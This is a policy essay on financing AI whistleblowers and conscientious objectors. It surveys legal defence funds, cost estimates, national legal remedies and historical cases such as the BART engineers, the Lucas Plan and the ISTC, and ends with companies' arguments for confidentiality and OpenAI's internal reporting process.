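Suppose an engineer has a 50% chance of winning $600,000 after three years, so her claim is worth $300,000 on average. If her savings will run out in nine months, she has to take whatever the company offers before then, and a company that knows this might offer $50,000. If a fund pays her lawyers and her rent until the hearing, she can refuse any offer well below $300,000. The case may also end sooner, because the company no longer gains by waiting.

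### What a case costs

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to sources of help, says that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, but the evidence for this range is thin. The only source AIWI gives is Fedweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*, which summarises the GAO report. The $20,000 is what one VA employee reported spending, before also losing a home. Another employee told GAO of $40,000 in fees. The Fedweek article does not mention $200,000.

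A case that goes to trial can cost much more. Proskauer, a law firm, reported that a federal court in California had upheld a $1.5 million verdict for a former junior auditor at the bank BofI and ordered the bank to pay $2.4 million towards his legal fees. The fee award is 12 times AIWI's upper figure. But AIWI points out that some whistleblowers pay nothing, for example because they stay anonymous and the employer never retaliates.

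AIWI also says that whistleblowers' incomes fall by 7% to 10% on average. This figure comes from *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos. The paper studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government. It compared each whistleblower with a similar colleague at the same firm and found incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, up to ten years after the lawsuit. But it used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of their actual pay, so a whistleblower who spent a year without pay and stayed in the same flat would show no loss.

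Judging by their online career profiles, 89 whistleblowers took about a year on average to find a new job. For 52% of them, the new job was at least as good as the old one. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial cost, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

Whistleblowers' health can suffer too. Bankhead (2010) reported on a study of 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. Thirteen described stress-related health problems, and at least eight suffered "devastating" financial consequences, including foreclosure and the loss of retirement savings. Yet these people had won their cases, and their median share of the money recovered was $3 million. The sample is too small and too successful to show how often whistleblowers are ruined, but it does show that a large payment at the end can come too late to save someone's home. AIWI also lists security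 and relocation among the possible costs but gives no figure for either.

### Three funds for AI insiders

AIWI's guide names three organisations that give AI insiders both free legal help and money. All three decide case by case.

The most specialised fund is the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, which belongs to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American nonprofit that the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. The fund pays only legal costs that arise in the United States. According to AIWI's *LASST*, employees, former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply without proving financial need. Relatives and journalists who support them can also apply, but the fund considers their need. It can cover advice before a disclosure on how and where to make it, and later subpoenas, technical experts and a claim against the employer. It prefers to pay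 after the applicant incurs an expense but can pay in advance if necessary.

The fund may have closed since November 2025, when AIWI last changed its guide, which presented the fund as open to applicants. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed on 3 April 2026, marks it inactive without giving a reason. The directory is not always reliable, and another of its entries, *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026), appears to name Psst.org wrongly as the parent organisation of AIWI's guide. But LASST's own fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, does not mention the fund in its account of recent work either. This evidence does not settle the matter, so anyone who needs the money would be safer asking LASST before relying on it.

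The fund's size is also unclear, since neither the fundraising page nor AIWI gives a balance or a total of grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records a 2025 grant of $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who finances AI safety work, but that grant went to LASST as a whole.

Psst.org started in September 2024, according to its appeal on the fundraising site Manifund (2024). It accepts current and former technology workers worldwide. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists legal fees, living expenses, security and mental health care among the costs the group can cover, which it can pay in advance. AIWI's guide adds that the group pays outside lawyers only to a limited extent. It has its own legal team, and Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* described a network of other lawyers who work free or for a share of any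 award. Psst.org co-founder Rebecca Petras told Semafor that the money came from a private technology foundation and individual donors.

Psst.org also tries to prevent retaliation, which would make a fund less necessary. Insiders can leave information in an encrypted store, called the Safe, until someone else reports a similar concern. They can then disclose together, which makes it harder for the employer to single anyone out. Jennifer Gibson, another co-founder, told TIME that she hoped to automate the matching so that even she would not see a deposit unless it matched another. The method suits problems that many employees can see, but an engineer who alone knows about a fault could wait indefinitely for a match.

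The Signals Network, which journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded in 2017, is older and helps people from any industry. Its *Whistleblower Protection Fund* gives grants only to people who have disclosed wrongdoing to the media or a public authority, or are in the process of doing so. Someone who has complained only to a manager does not qualify, although the organisation gives free advice to people who are still deciding whether to disclose. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024), applicants state how much they need, whether they could pay it themselves, which other donors they have approached and whether they know anyone at the organisation. Staff assess the application, then three members of the organisation's two boards decide.

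The Signals Network is the only one of the three with detailed public figures. It reported receiving 151 requests in 2024 and supporting 40 people, 13 of them with money (The Signals Network, 2025). In 2025 it reported 556 requests and 79 people supported (*Impact Report 2025*, 2026). The share of requests that led to support fell from 26% to 14%. About nine of the 79 cases came from technology and AI, based on the 11% share given in *2025 in focus*.

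These terms matter to someone deciding whether to speak out. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* warns that nobody can reasonably rely on its help in advance. An engineer who expects $130,000 of costs and thinks she has a 14% chance of getting them all paid should value the fund at about $18,000. Her real chance may be better, since many requests may fall outside the organisation's remit, but she cannot know. A fund that promised help beforehand, on published conditions, would bring more people forward than one that decided generously afterwards.

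### Two years for a dismissed engineer

Suppose the San Francisco engineer challenges her dismissal, which came three weeks after she warned a federal agency. She finds a new job after a year, which is about average, and the case settles without a trial at the end of the second year. The amounts below are illustrative, and the LASST column assumes that its fund is still open. "Yes" means that a fund accepts costs of that kind, but it may not pay the whole bill.

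| Cost over two years | Amount | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $120,000 | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Court costs and technical experts | $20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rent and household bills, 12 months at $7,000 | $84,000 | No | Yes | Yes, but not long term |
| Health insurance, 12 months at $1,000 | $12,000 | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Counselling | $10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
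| Home and digital security | $9,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moving house | $15,000 | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Total | $270,000 | | | |

If LASST paid every legal bill, the whistleblower would still need $130,000. The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its entire protection programme in the year to June 2026. If it or Psst.org gave her $20,000, a large grant relative to that budget, she would still be $110,000 short.

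The timing of payments creates a smaller gap. Legal costs of $140,000 over 24 months come to about $5,800 a month. If LASST reimbursed each bill three months late, she would have to keep about $17,500 of her own money tied up throughout the case.

None of the funds offers to replace her salary. Gitau and colleagues estimated median pay for an Anthropic engineer at $557,000, and at that rate a year without work costs more than twice the table's total. The two sums overlap, because she would have paid her rent from her salary. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity at OpenAI, and funds of this size could not cover a loss like that either.

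An engineer who has earned that much for several years may be able to pay the whole $270,000 from savings, unless most of her wealth is in shares she cannot sell. The funds therefore matter most to junior staff and contractors, who earn less, and to foreign workers who may have to leave the country when they lose their jobs.

### The BART engineers

Professional bodies offered an older kind of help. In 1971 Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, three engineers at the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was building a railway around San Francisco, became worried about the testing of its automatic train control. They told their managers, who did little. They then went to a member of BART's board, and the dispute reached the newspapers. BART dismissed all three in March 1972. That October, three weeks after the railway opened, a faulty component sent a train the wrong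 speed command, and the train ran off the end of the track at Fremont.

The engineers sued, and in January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers an argument without joining the case. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise that the employer will not dismiss the engineer for carrying out a professional duty to protect the public. It did not ask the court to find that the three had been right about the trains.

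No court ruled on this argument, because the engineers settled shortly before the trial. They had at first denied to their managers that they were behind the disclosures, which would have hurt their case with a jury. The settlement was reportedly $75,000, of which their lawyers took 40%, leaving each engineer about $15,000. All three had been out of work for months, and Hjortsvang for more than a year, before they found other jobs. In 1978 an IEEE committee gave them an award for service in the public interest.

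The IEEE's brief added authority to the engineers' case, and a ruling in their favour could have protected thousands of others. But the brief came almost three years after the dismissals, when the engineers had already suffered the worst of the financial damage.

### Public money and payment by the employer

Governments can also pay these costs, or make the employer pay them. Article 20 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give whistleblowers free, independent advice, and legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil ones. Member states may also offer financial assistance and psychological support during legal proceedings, but they do not have to.

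France has gone further by letting judges order employers to advance money for legal costs when a whistleblower challenges retaliation in court. If the report has seriously damaged the whistleblower's finances, the judge can also order an advance for living expenses, and can decide at any point that the whistleblower may keep the money. An engineer in a frontier developer's Paris office could ask a court for most of what the American funds provide, without depending on a donor.

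In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower has seven days to apply to an employment tribunal for interim relief. If the tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to take the person back or, if the employer refuses, to keep paying them until the final decision. The whistleblower keeps the wages even if they lose. Few people can prepare a convincing application in that time unless they already have a lawyer, so even a modest fund for early legal advice could help whistleblowers secure much larger sums from their employers.

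The American equivalent is preliminary reinstatement. The Department of Labor can order an employer to take a worker back once an initial investigation finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, under an aviation procedure that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would borrow. An appeal does not suspend the order, though judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it at this stage. If half of the San Francisco engineer's pay was cash, reinstatement would bring her about $23,000 a month, almost three times her household bills and insurance. The company would object to giving someone it no longer trusts access to its most sensitive systems again. The British option, which continues her pay without returning her to work, would meet that objection.

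Many American whistleblower laws also require an employer who loses to pay the worker's legal fees. Courts usually start by multiplying a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. This worked for the BofI auditor, but only after a trial, and the bank could still appeal. It doesn't help workers who lose. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* found that only 3.6% of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, won relief at the first administrative stage in the law's first three years.

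Fee-shifting also gives lawyers little reason to take uncertain cases without payment in advance. A lawyer who wins half of such cases, and is paid the normal rate only for the wins, earns half the normal rate overall and needs a share of the client's damages or of a whistleblower reward to make up the difference. AIWI says lawyers in clear fraud cases take 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. But a report of a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty and so no reward, so defence funds matter more in AI safety cases than in fraud cases.

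### Donors, credibility and scale

Private donors may prefer cases that suit their own aims. LASST campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, donates to The Signals Network. An engineer with evidence against a company these donors dislike might find help more easily than one with evidence against an AI safety organisation.

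The funds have some safeguards. In *Donors and Financials*, The Signals Network reserves the right to refuse or return gifts that might undermine its independence, and a committee decides on its grants. An applicant rejected by one fund can try another with different donors. But outsiders cannot check how the funds choose applicants, because most cases have to stay secret. Seventy-eight of the 79 people The Signals Network helped in 2025 remained anonymous. The funds could publish how many applications they receive and accept for each industry and type of concern, merging small groups so that no one could be identified.

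Outside support can also damage a witness's credibility. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) attacked Jacob Coxon, whose warnings about AI had gone viral. Coxon had denied having outside help, but Smith cited reporting that a public relations firm had been involved. The allegation, fair or not, has no bearing on whether Coxon's warnings were correct.

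A company may also use legal proceedings to find out who is paying its critics. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit that helped draft SB 53, and asked about its financial backers, according to The Decoder. Encode's Nathan Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas related to its legal dispute with Elon Musk. LASST was among at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. OpenAI had a plausible reason to question LASST, which had helped write a brief in the Musk case. But a whistleblower backed by LASST could be drawn into such a dispute, and the risk would be lower with a fund that did no campaigning.

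Companies routinely pay for lawyers to represent their executives and staff, and few people treat this as proof that those witnesses are lying. Whistleblowers who go public can reduce suspicion about their funding by disclosing it at the start, so that critics cannot expose it later. Anonymous whistleblowers cannot do this, since naming the fund might help their employer identify them.

Employers might also fear that free lawyers will encourage weak claims. Paying costs does make all claims cheaper to bring, including weak ones. But unlike a reward, a grant towards a legal bill leaves the recipient no richer, and a fund with little money has a strong reason to reject hopeless cases. Early advice can also stop a claim before it starts. The Signals Network says it has helped some people decide not to proceed.

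The objection about size is the hardest to answer. ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, lists net assets of about $1.49 million in June 2023 and $571,000 two years later. The Signals Network said in *289% increase in 2025!* (2025) that it had considered cutting its protection programme and fund. New donations averted the cuts, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* lists a grant of $600,000 over three years from 2026. But demand has grown faster than donations. The Signals Network's *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026) reports that 220 people asked for help in the first three months of 2026.

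An adequate fund for AI whistleblowers would nevertheless be small by the industry's standards. Ten cases a year like the one in the table would cost $2.7 million, less than the average stock-based pay of two OpenAI employees. That fund would cover the bills of people who have already decided to report, but an engineer who also lost her shares would still need back pay from a court, or another job.

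## The case for financing other work for those who object

An engineer can think a project is wrong even if it is legal and the authorities know about it. She has nothing to report, so whistleblower laws and defence funds do little for her. If she refuses the work, she needs other work that uses her skills. Without it, only people with large savings or few dependants can easily afford to object, and society loses what the others might have built elsewhere.

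Help could take four forms:

- reassignment, in which the employer lets the objector move to another project
- job-search pay, in which a fund supports them between jobs
- project grants, which let them found or join an organisation doing other work
- conversion, in which the employer turns its own staff and equipment to a different product.

Reassignment costs outsiders nothing, since the employer keeps paying the salary. Conversion is the most ambitious option, because it requires new products and new customers as well as willing staff.

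### Protest and refusal at Google

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google then published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and withdrew from the project in 2019.

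Jack Poulson resigned over Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine. The project became public in the same year, and Google later ended it. AIWI lists collective action by employees as the support he received, so his resignation was one of several pressures on the company.

Objectors had less success in 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, although xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its own models. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, engineers at Anthropic expressed unease during the dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

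Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic in an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly 1,000. Some employees also backed Anthropic in a personal capacity in a court filing.

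Far fewer people are known to have left than to have signed a letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. People give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, though some signatories may also have thought they could achieve more by staying.

More than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified military AI contract. Google signed it anyway, The Next Web reported. One explanation, quoted in Fortune, is that Google learned from Maven how to make protest harder. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. It had removed the weapons commitment from its website in February 2025.

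In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked the company to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people. Fortune reported that they wanted an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, as well as an end to military use of Google's AI by Israel and the United States. Middle East Eye reported 98% support in a vote among members of one of the unions. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Both statements can be true, since the union polled only its own members. Google rejected the request but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

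Doctors and nurses in Britain already have a right of this kind. The Abortion Act 1967 lets those with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in an abortion, unless the woman's life or health is in grave danger. The hospital finds someone else, and the objector carries on with other patients.

AI work is harder to divide than nursing. A nurse can avoid one procedure, but a researcher who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, contributes to every use of it, including military ones. The DeepMind campaigners seem to recognise this, because they have considered "research strikes" in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Reassignment would suit an engineer who objects to writing targeting software, but it would do little for one who objects to building frontier models at all, since her employer may have little other work to offer. The reported demand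 also leaves open whether Google would have to find another post for someone who refused. Without that requirement, an objector could exercise the right to refuse and then lose her job because there was nothing else for her to do.

### Careers after leaving

Objectors who leave may need money to live on while they look for work. Defence funds such as those of Psst.org and The Signals Network are for people with information to disclose, so someone who resigns on principle with nothing to disclose has no obvious fund to ask.

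Such a fund need not be expensive. At the $8,000 a month assumed earlier for household bills and insurance, supporting one person for six months would cost $48,000. Supporting ten objectors a year would cost $480,000, less than a fifth of the $2.7 million that ten legal cases would cost. Many engineers from frontier developers would find work within six months, and those with savings might not need the money.

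Project grants exist, but donors seldom give them to people for refusing. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for people to move into work on AI risk, but it chooses applicants for what they plan to do next. A suggestion on LessWrong to repay part of the equity Daniel Kokotajlo had risked came closer to paying for a refusal.

Some well-known objectors have built new careers this way. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations. Poulson founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that tracks technology companies' government contracts, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. All three were already in the news when they looked for support. An engineer who resigns quietly has a weaker pitch to donors, even if her reasons are as good.

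Anthropic, the most successful venture by people who left an AI company, relied on investors rather than grants. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction, and five years later it was in a position to refuse the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic also trains frontier models, so an engineer who thinks nobody should build such systems yet would object to its work too. Whether a new project counts as "other work" depends on what the person objected to.

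### The Lucas Plan

The aim of conversion is to change the work so that nobody has to leave. The best-known attempt took place at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of aircraft systems. Defence made up about half of the company's output, according to *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017). Lucas had cut some 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975, and shop stewards (elected union representatives) from its thirteen sites had formed a joint committee to resist further losses.

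In November 1974 the committee met Tony Benn, the industry minister, who advised its members to list the company's skills and machines and think about what else they could make. They wrote to 180 outside academics, but only three replied. Thorne recounts in *Shaping digital futures in work and society* that workers answering a questionnaire suggested 150 products, including a gas-powered heat pump and a bus that could also run on railway lines. Others proposed dialysis machines and a vehicle for children with spina bifida. The committee published its 200-page plan in January 1976.

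The plan was only partly a moral protest. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) listed two aims in it, first to protect members' right to work and second to make things that society needed. Some stewards opposed arms production on principle. Phil Asquith, who belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, said the stewards would no longer lobby for military orders, although some had done so before. Other stewards may have cared mainly about their jobs.

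Management rejected the plan within months. It argued that military aircraft were themselves useful, and it expected defence orders to bring in about £200 million over the next decade. Ministers sent the committee back to the official trade unions. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, was sympathetic but thought a large move out of defence would take about five years. He warned that winning new markets could require years of heavy investment and that the new jobs must not harm workers in firms already serving those markets.

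The company supported only the heat pump. It first dismissed the idea as commercially unviable, although its managers at Burnley had seen a forecast that the European market would be worth nearly £1 billion by 1985. It later matched a government grant for a trial. Asquith, who helped to assemble the pump, recalled that it "worked like a dream". Few of the 150 products got beyond research and development.

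The Lucas plan may have done more to save jobs. Management proposed about 2,000 redundancies in 1977, but Lucas lost only about 100 of those posts. Thorne counts this as a partial success, though ordinary union resistance might have saved many of the other jobs without a plan.

The Lucas Plan failed to convert the company to civilian production because the workers could design alternatives but could not decide what the company invested in. AI staff face an easier technical problem, since Google already has plenty of civilian uses for a model and would not need to retool a factory. The DeepMind staff therefore want Google to stop serving particular customers and have not asked it to invent new products. But Google would lose military revenue and influence if it agreed, and the staff have no more control over that choice than the Lucas stewards had over investment.

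### The International Science and Technology Center

Governments have tried project grants on a much larger scale. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their pay or their jobs, and Western governments feared the scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which would pay these scientists to do civilian research. It began funding projects in 1994.

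The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) is the largest trial of the idea that money can draw experts out of dangerous work, though the scientists it funded did not have to object to weapons work.

Teams applied through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each proposal. American reviewers then checked its scientific merit and whether it might help someone build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. The centre paid these scientists directly, at about $20 to $22 a day, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

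By the end of 2007 the ISTC had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants (Gerber and Ball, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, 2008). That is about $11,300 per participant, including equipment and overheads. The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now gives a total of more than $1.6 billion. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first executive director, had expected it to last ten years. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, saying that the centre had completed its mission, but hosted it until 2015. Schweitzer's *The life and legacy of Moscow’s science center* (2012) credits the centre with greatly reducing the danger and says that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part.

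The number of participants overstates how far the scientists had moved into other work, because for many of them the grant was a second income. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in a 1996 review that most of the scientists still worked at institutes that developed weapons. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them, and auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year.

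Donors also struggled to identify the right people. The State Department relied on the scientists' own governments to certify their weapons experience. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported that much of the money in a similar US Energy Department programme had gone to scientists who did not claim to have worked on weapons. About 15% of the scientists in the cases that GAO examined were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons.

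### What the grants changed

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. The survey oversampled ISTC grantees and rejected applicants. Only 7.4% of the scientists contacted refused to take part.

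Of the Russian scientists surveyed, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper of the same name that grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

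If the grants caused the whole gap, 13 scientists changed their minds for every 100 grants. At the ISTC's average cost, that would be about $87,000 for each scientist who stopped considering such a move, which a government worried about nuclear weapons would think very cheap.

But the grants may not have caused the whole gap. Scientists who win international grants tend to have better prospects at home, and may already feel closer to the West. Comparing them with rejected applicants would remove some of this difference, but about three-quarters of the people without grants had never applied for one. The interviewers also told people that the study would evaluate Western support for Russian science, so grantees had a reason to please their funders with their answers. And scientists who say they would consider a move may never make one.

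The sample is another weakness, because the survey covered open institutes, which did both civilian and military research, but not the closed ones that specialised in weapons. The omission may not matter much, since Ball and Gerber found that scientists with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go. They later reached 600 scientists at closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews, and few people would tell a colleague that they might work for North Korea.

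An earlier programme provides stronger evidence on a narrower question. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists with at least three recent papers in leading journals. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists just above this threshold with those just below it, who were probably similar in other ways. The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and made them more likely to stay in research. However, in a 2011 draft, Ganguli found that the $500 grants reduced emigration only from Moscow, and that a separate grant for research teams seemed to help their leaders move abroad.

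Small payments can keep experts in civilian research when the alternative is poverty. AI engineers, however, get rich from the work they might refuse.

### Replacement and the case for staying

Sceptics argue that financing engineers' departures achieves little because the company hires replacements. Maven is evidence for their view, since the programme continued after Google withdrew, and Computer Weekly reports that it has helped to select targets in the Iran war. If a whole company's withdrawal did not stop Maven, one engineer's resignation is unlikely to stop another project.

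Many objectors want no part in a project, whether or not it goes ahead. A donor who cares about results should also consider what the objector does next. If a company takes three months to replace an engineer, and the replacement is 90% as productive, the old project loses about a third of a year's work over the first year. A safety project that could not otherwise have hired her gains a full year's work. Most of the benefit then comes from the new work, so a donor should ask how useful that work is before counting the damage to the old project. The balance changes if the objector has rare skills or if a whole team leaves together.

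Departures can also leave a company without its critics. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, and are also those most likely to have fought to improve it. If a fund helped every worried safety researcher to resign, managers would face less opposition, and fewer potential whistleblowers would have access to current evidence.

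Shane Jones shows what an objector can achieve by staying. He warned that Microsoft's AI image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, took his concerns to regulators, and still works at the company. Microsoft never withdrew the product, but it updated some of the safety features. Google, by contrast, signed its military contract even though 20 of its directors and vice presidents objected. Staying only helps if managers are willing to listen or the objector is willing to go to someone outside the company.

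Money for other work might even help objectors stay at their companies. An engineer who knows she could live for six months without a salary can object more openly, because she would lose less if she were dismissed. The fund therefore lowers L in the earlier calculation even if she never uses it. As with defence funds, this works only if the fund promises the money in advance. Reassignment also keeps the objector inside the company, where colleagues can still hear her reasons.

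### Equity and the donor's choice

No charity can match what frontier developers pay, but it does not have to, because an objector will give up some income for the sake of her conscience. A grant only has to cover the rest of her loss. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, the median that Gitau and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, and could earn $200,000 at a nonprofit. She would lose $357,000 a year by moving. If she would give up as much as $250,000 of that to avoid the project, a grant of $107,000 a year would be enough. A colleague who would give up only $50,000 would need $307,000. A third, who would give up $400,000, would leave anyway, so a grant would only make her more comfortable.

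Grants therefore affect only a limited group who are already close to leaving. That group is probably smaller at OpenAI, where stock-based pay averages $1.5 million. The ISTC had a far easier task, because about $20 a day was five times the average wage. Junior staff, contractors and people whose shares have already vested are the most likely to respond to sums a donor can afford.

Donors also decide whose objections deserve support. A donor who fears that AI will escape human control might pay a researcher to leave a frontier developer but reject an engineer who refuses to work on military surveillance. Another might do the reverse. The ISTC's donors made such choices openly. American reviewers screened out proposals that conflicted with US policy, including work with institutes in Belarus, which was excluded over human rights concerns. Such screening is reasonable for governments pursuing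 a foreign policy, but it is harder to justify for a fund that claims to protect freedom of conscience.

The Soros programme used a more neutral method. Its staff counted publications instead of judging opinions, and the first payments went out within four months. An AI fund could similarly pay a fixed sum to anyone who had worked on a frontier model and resigned. Some of the money would go to people without a moral objection, just as the Energy Department paid scientists who had never worked on weapons. A panel that tested each applicant's sincerity would waste less, but it would favour people who could describe their reasons in terms the donors liked. A small payment would limit the waste without a panel, because few engineers on $557,000 a year would give up their jobs for $48,000 unless they already wanted to leave.

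## The companies' case for confidentiality and internal channels

AI companies prefer that employees raise safety concerns internally and keep technical secrets confidential. When the Right to Warn signatories asked for more freedom to speak in 2024, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Confidentiality and internal reporting protect companies from embarrassment, but there are also good arguments for them.

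### Speed, context and secrecy

The people who can fix a fault fastest usually work for the company. In the hypothetical case of the San Francisco engineer, her manager closed the open route to the internet before the test began. A federal agency would have had to find an official who understood the test system and then ask the company for records, and the test might have started by then.

Employers also have a legal reason to act quickly on internal reports. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Debevoise, describes a US Department of Justice programme for companies that report their own wrongdoing. A company that does so promptly, and within 120 days of an internal complaint, can earn a presumption that the department will not prosecute. An internal report can therefore reach the authorities through the company. The programme covers only crimes,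 so this incentive does not extend to warnings about dangers that break no law.

A whistleblower can also misinterpret an accurate fact. Debevoise reminds employers that people with valid concerns may not know what else the company had to weigh. AI companies, for example, often test versions of a model without the safeguards included in the public product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI gave outside testers such a version of its GPT-5.5 model. An engineer who saw only those test results might tell a reporter that the public product would help terrorists build a weapon. A colleague could clear up the mistake in minutes, but a published correction seldom reaches everyone who read the story. A false alarm also makes later, valid warnings easier to dismiss.

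Some disclosures are dangerous even when they are accurate. For example, details of how a company guards an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, could help someone steal them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Commercial secrets deserve some protection too. A company may spend millions on experiments to find a training method that can be described on one page. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that tolerates one well-meant leak may find it harder to sue over the next. When OpenAI (2026) published its current whistleblowing policy, it said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, and cited the technology's implications for national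 security.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that the laws could expose trade secrets. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047 but criticised its whistleblower terms. The company then openly supported SB 53, which covers fewer workers and sets a higher threshold for what they can disclose. Anthropic seems to have objected to the breadth of the protection rather than to the principle.

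These arguments are much stronger against giving documents to the press than against reporting confidentially to a regulator. An engineer can tell an official that a model escaped its test system without handing over the weights. OpenAI accepts this by making its ban on revealing trade secrets subject to the right to make protected disclosures. The argument about speed also holds only if someone inside the company acts on the report, which depends on how the internal channel works.

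### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024 and published a three-page whistleblowing policy that October. The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January allows anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, to report concerns. It mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union.

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including deliberate breaches of AI safety rules. An employee can report it to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, security investigators or the Integrity Line. The process then has six steps:

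1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns credible allegations to an investigator, usually from its compliance, employee relations or security teams.
3. The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another suitable team decides whether anyone broke a law or policy.
5. The investigator agrees the outcome, including any discipline, with human resources and the appropriate manager.
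6. The company updates the person who reported within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells them when it has resolved the issue.

In some cases, such as harassment or retaliation, the company may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

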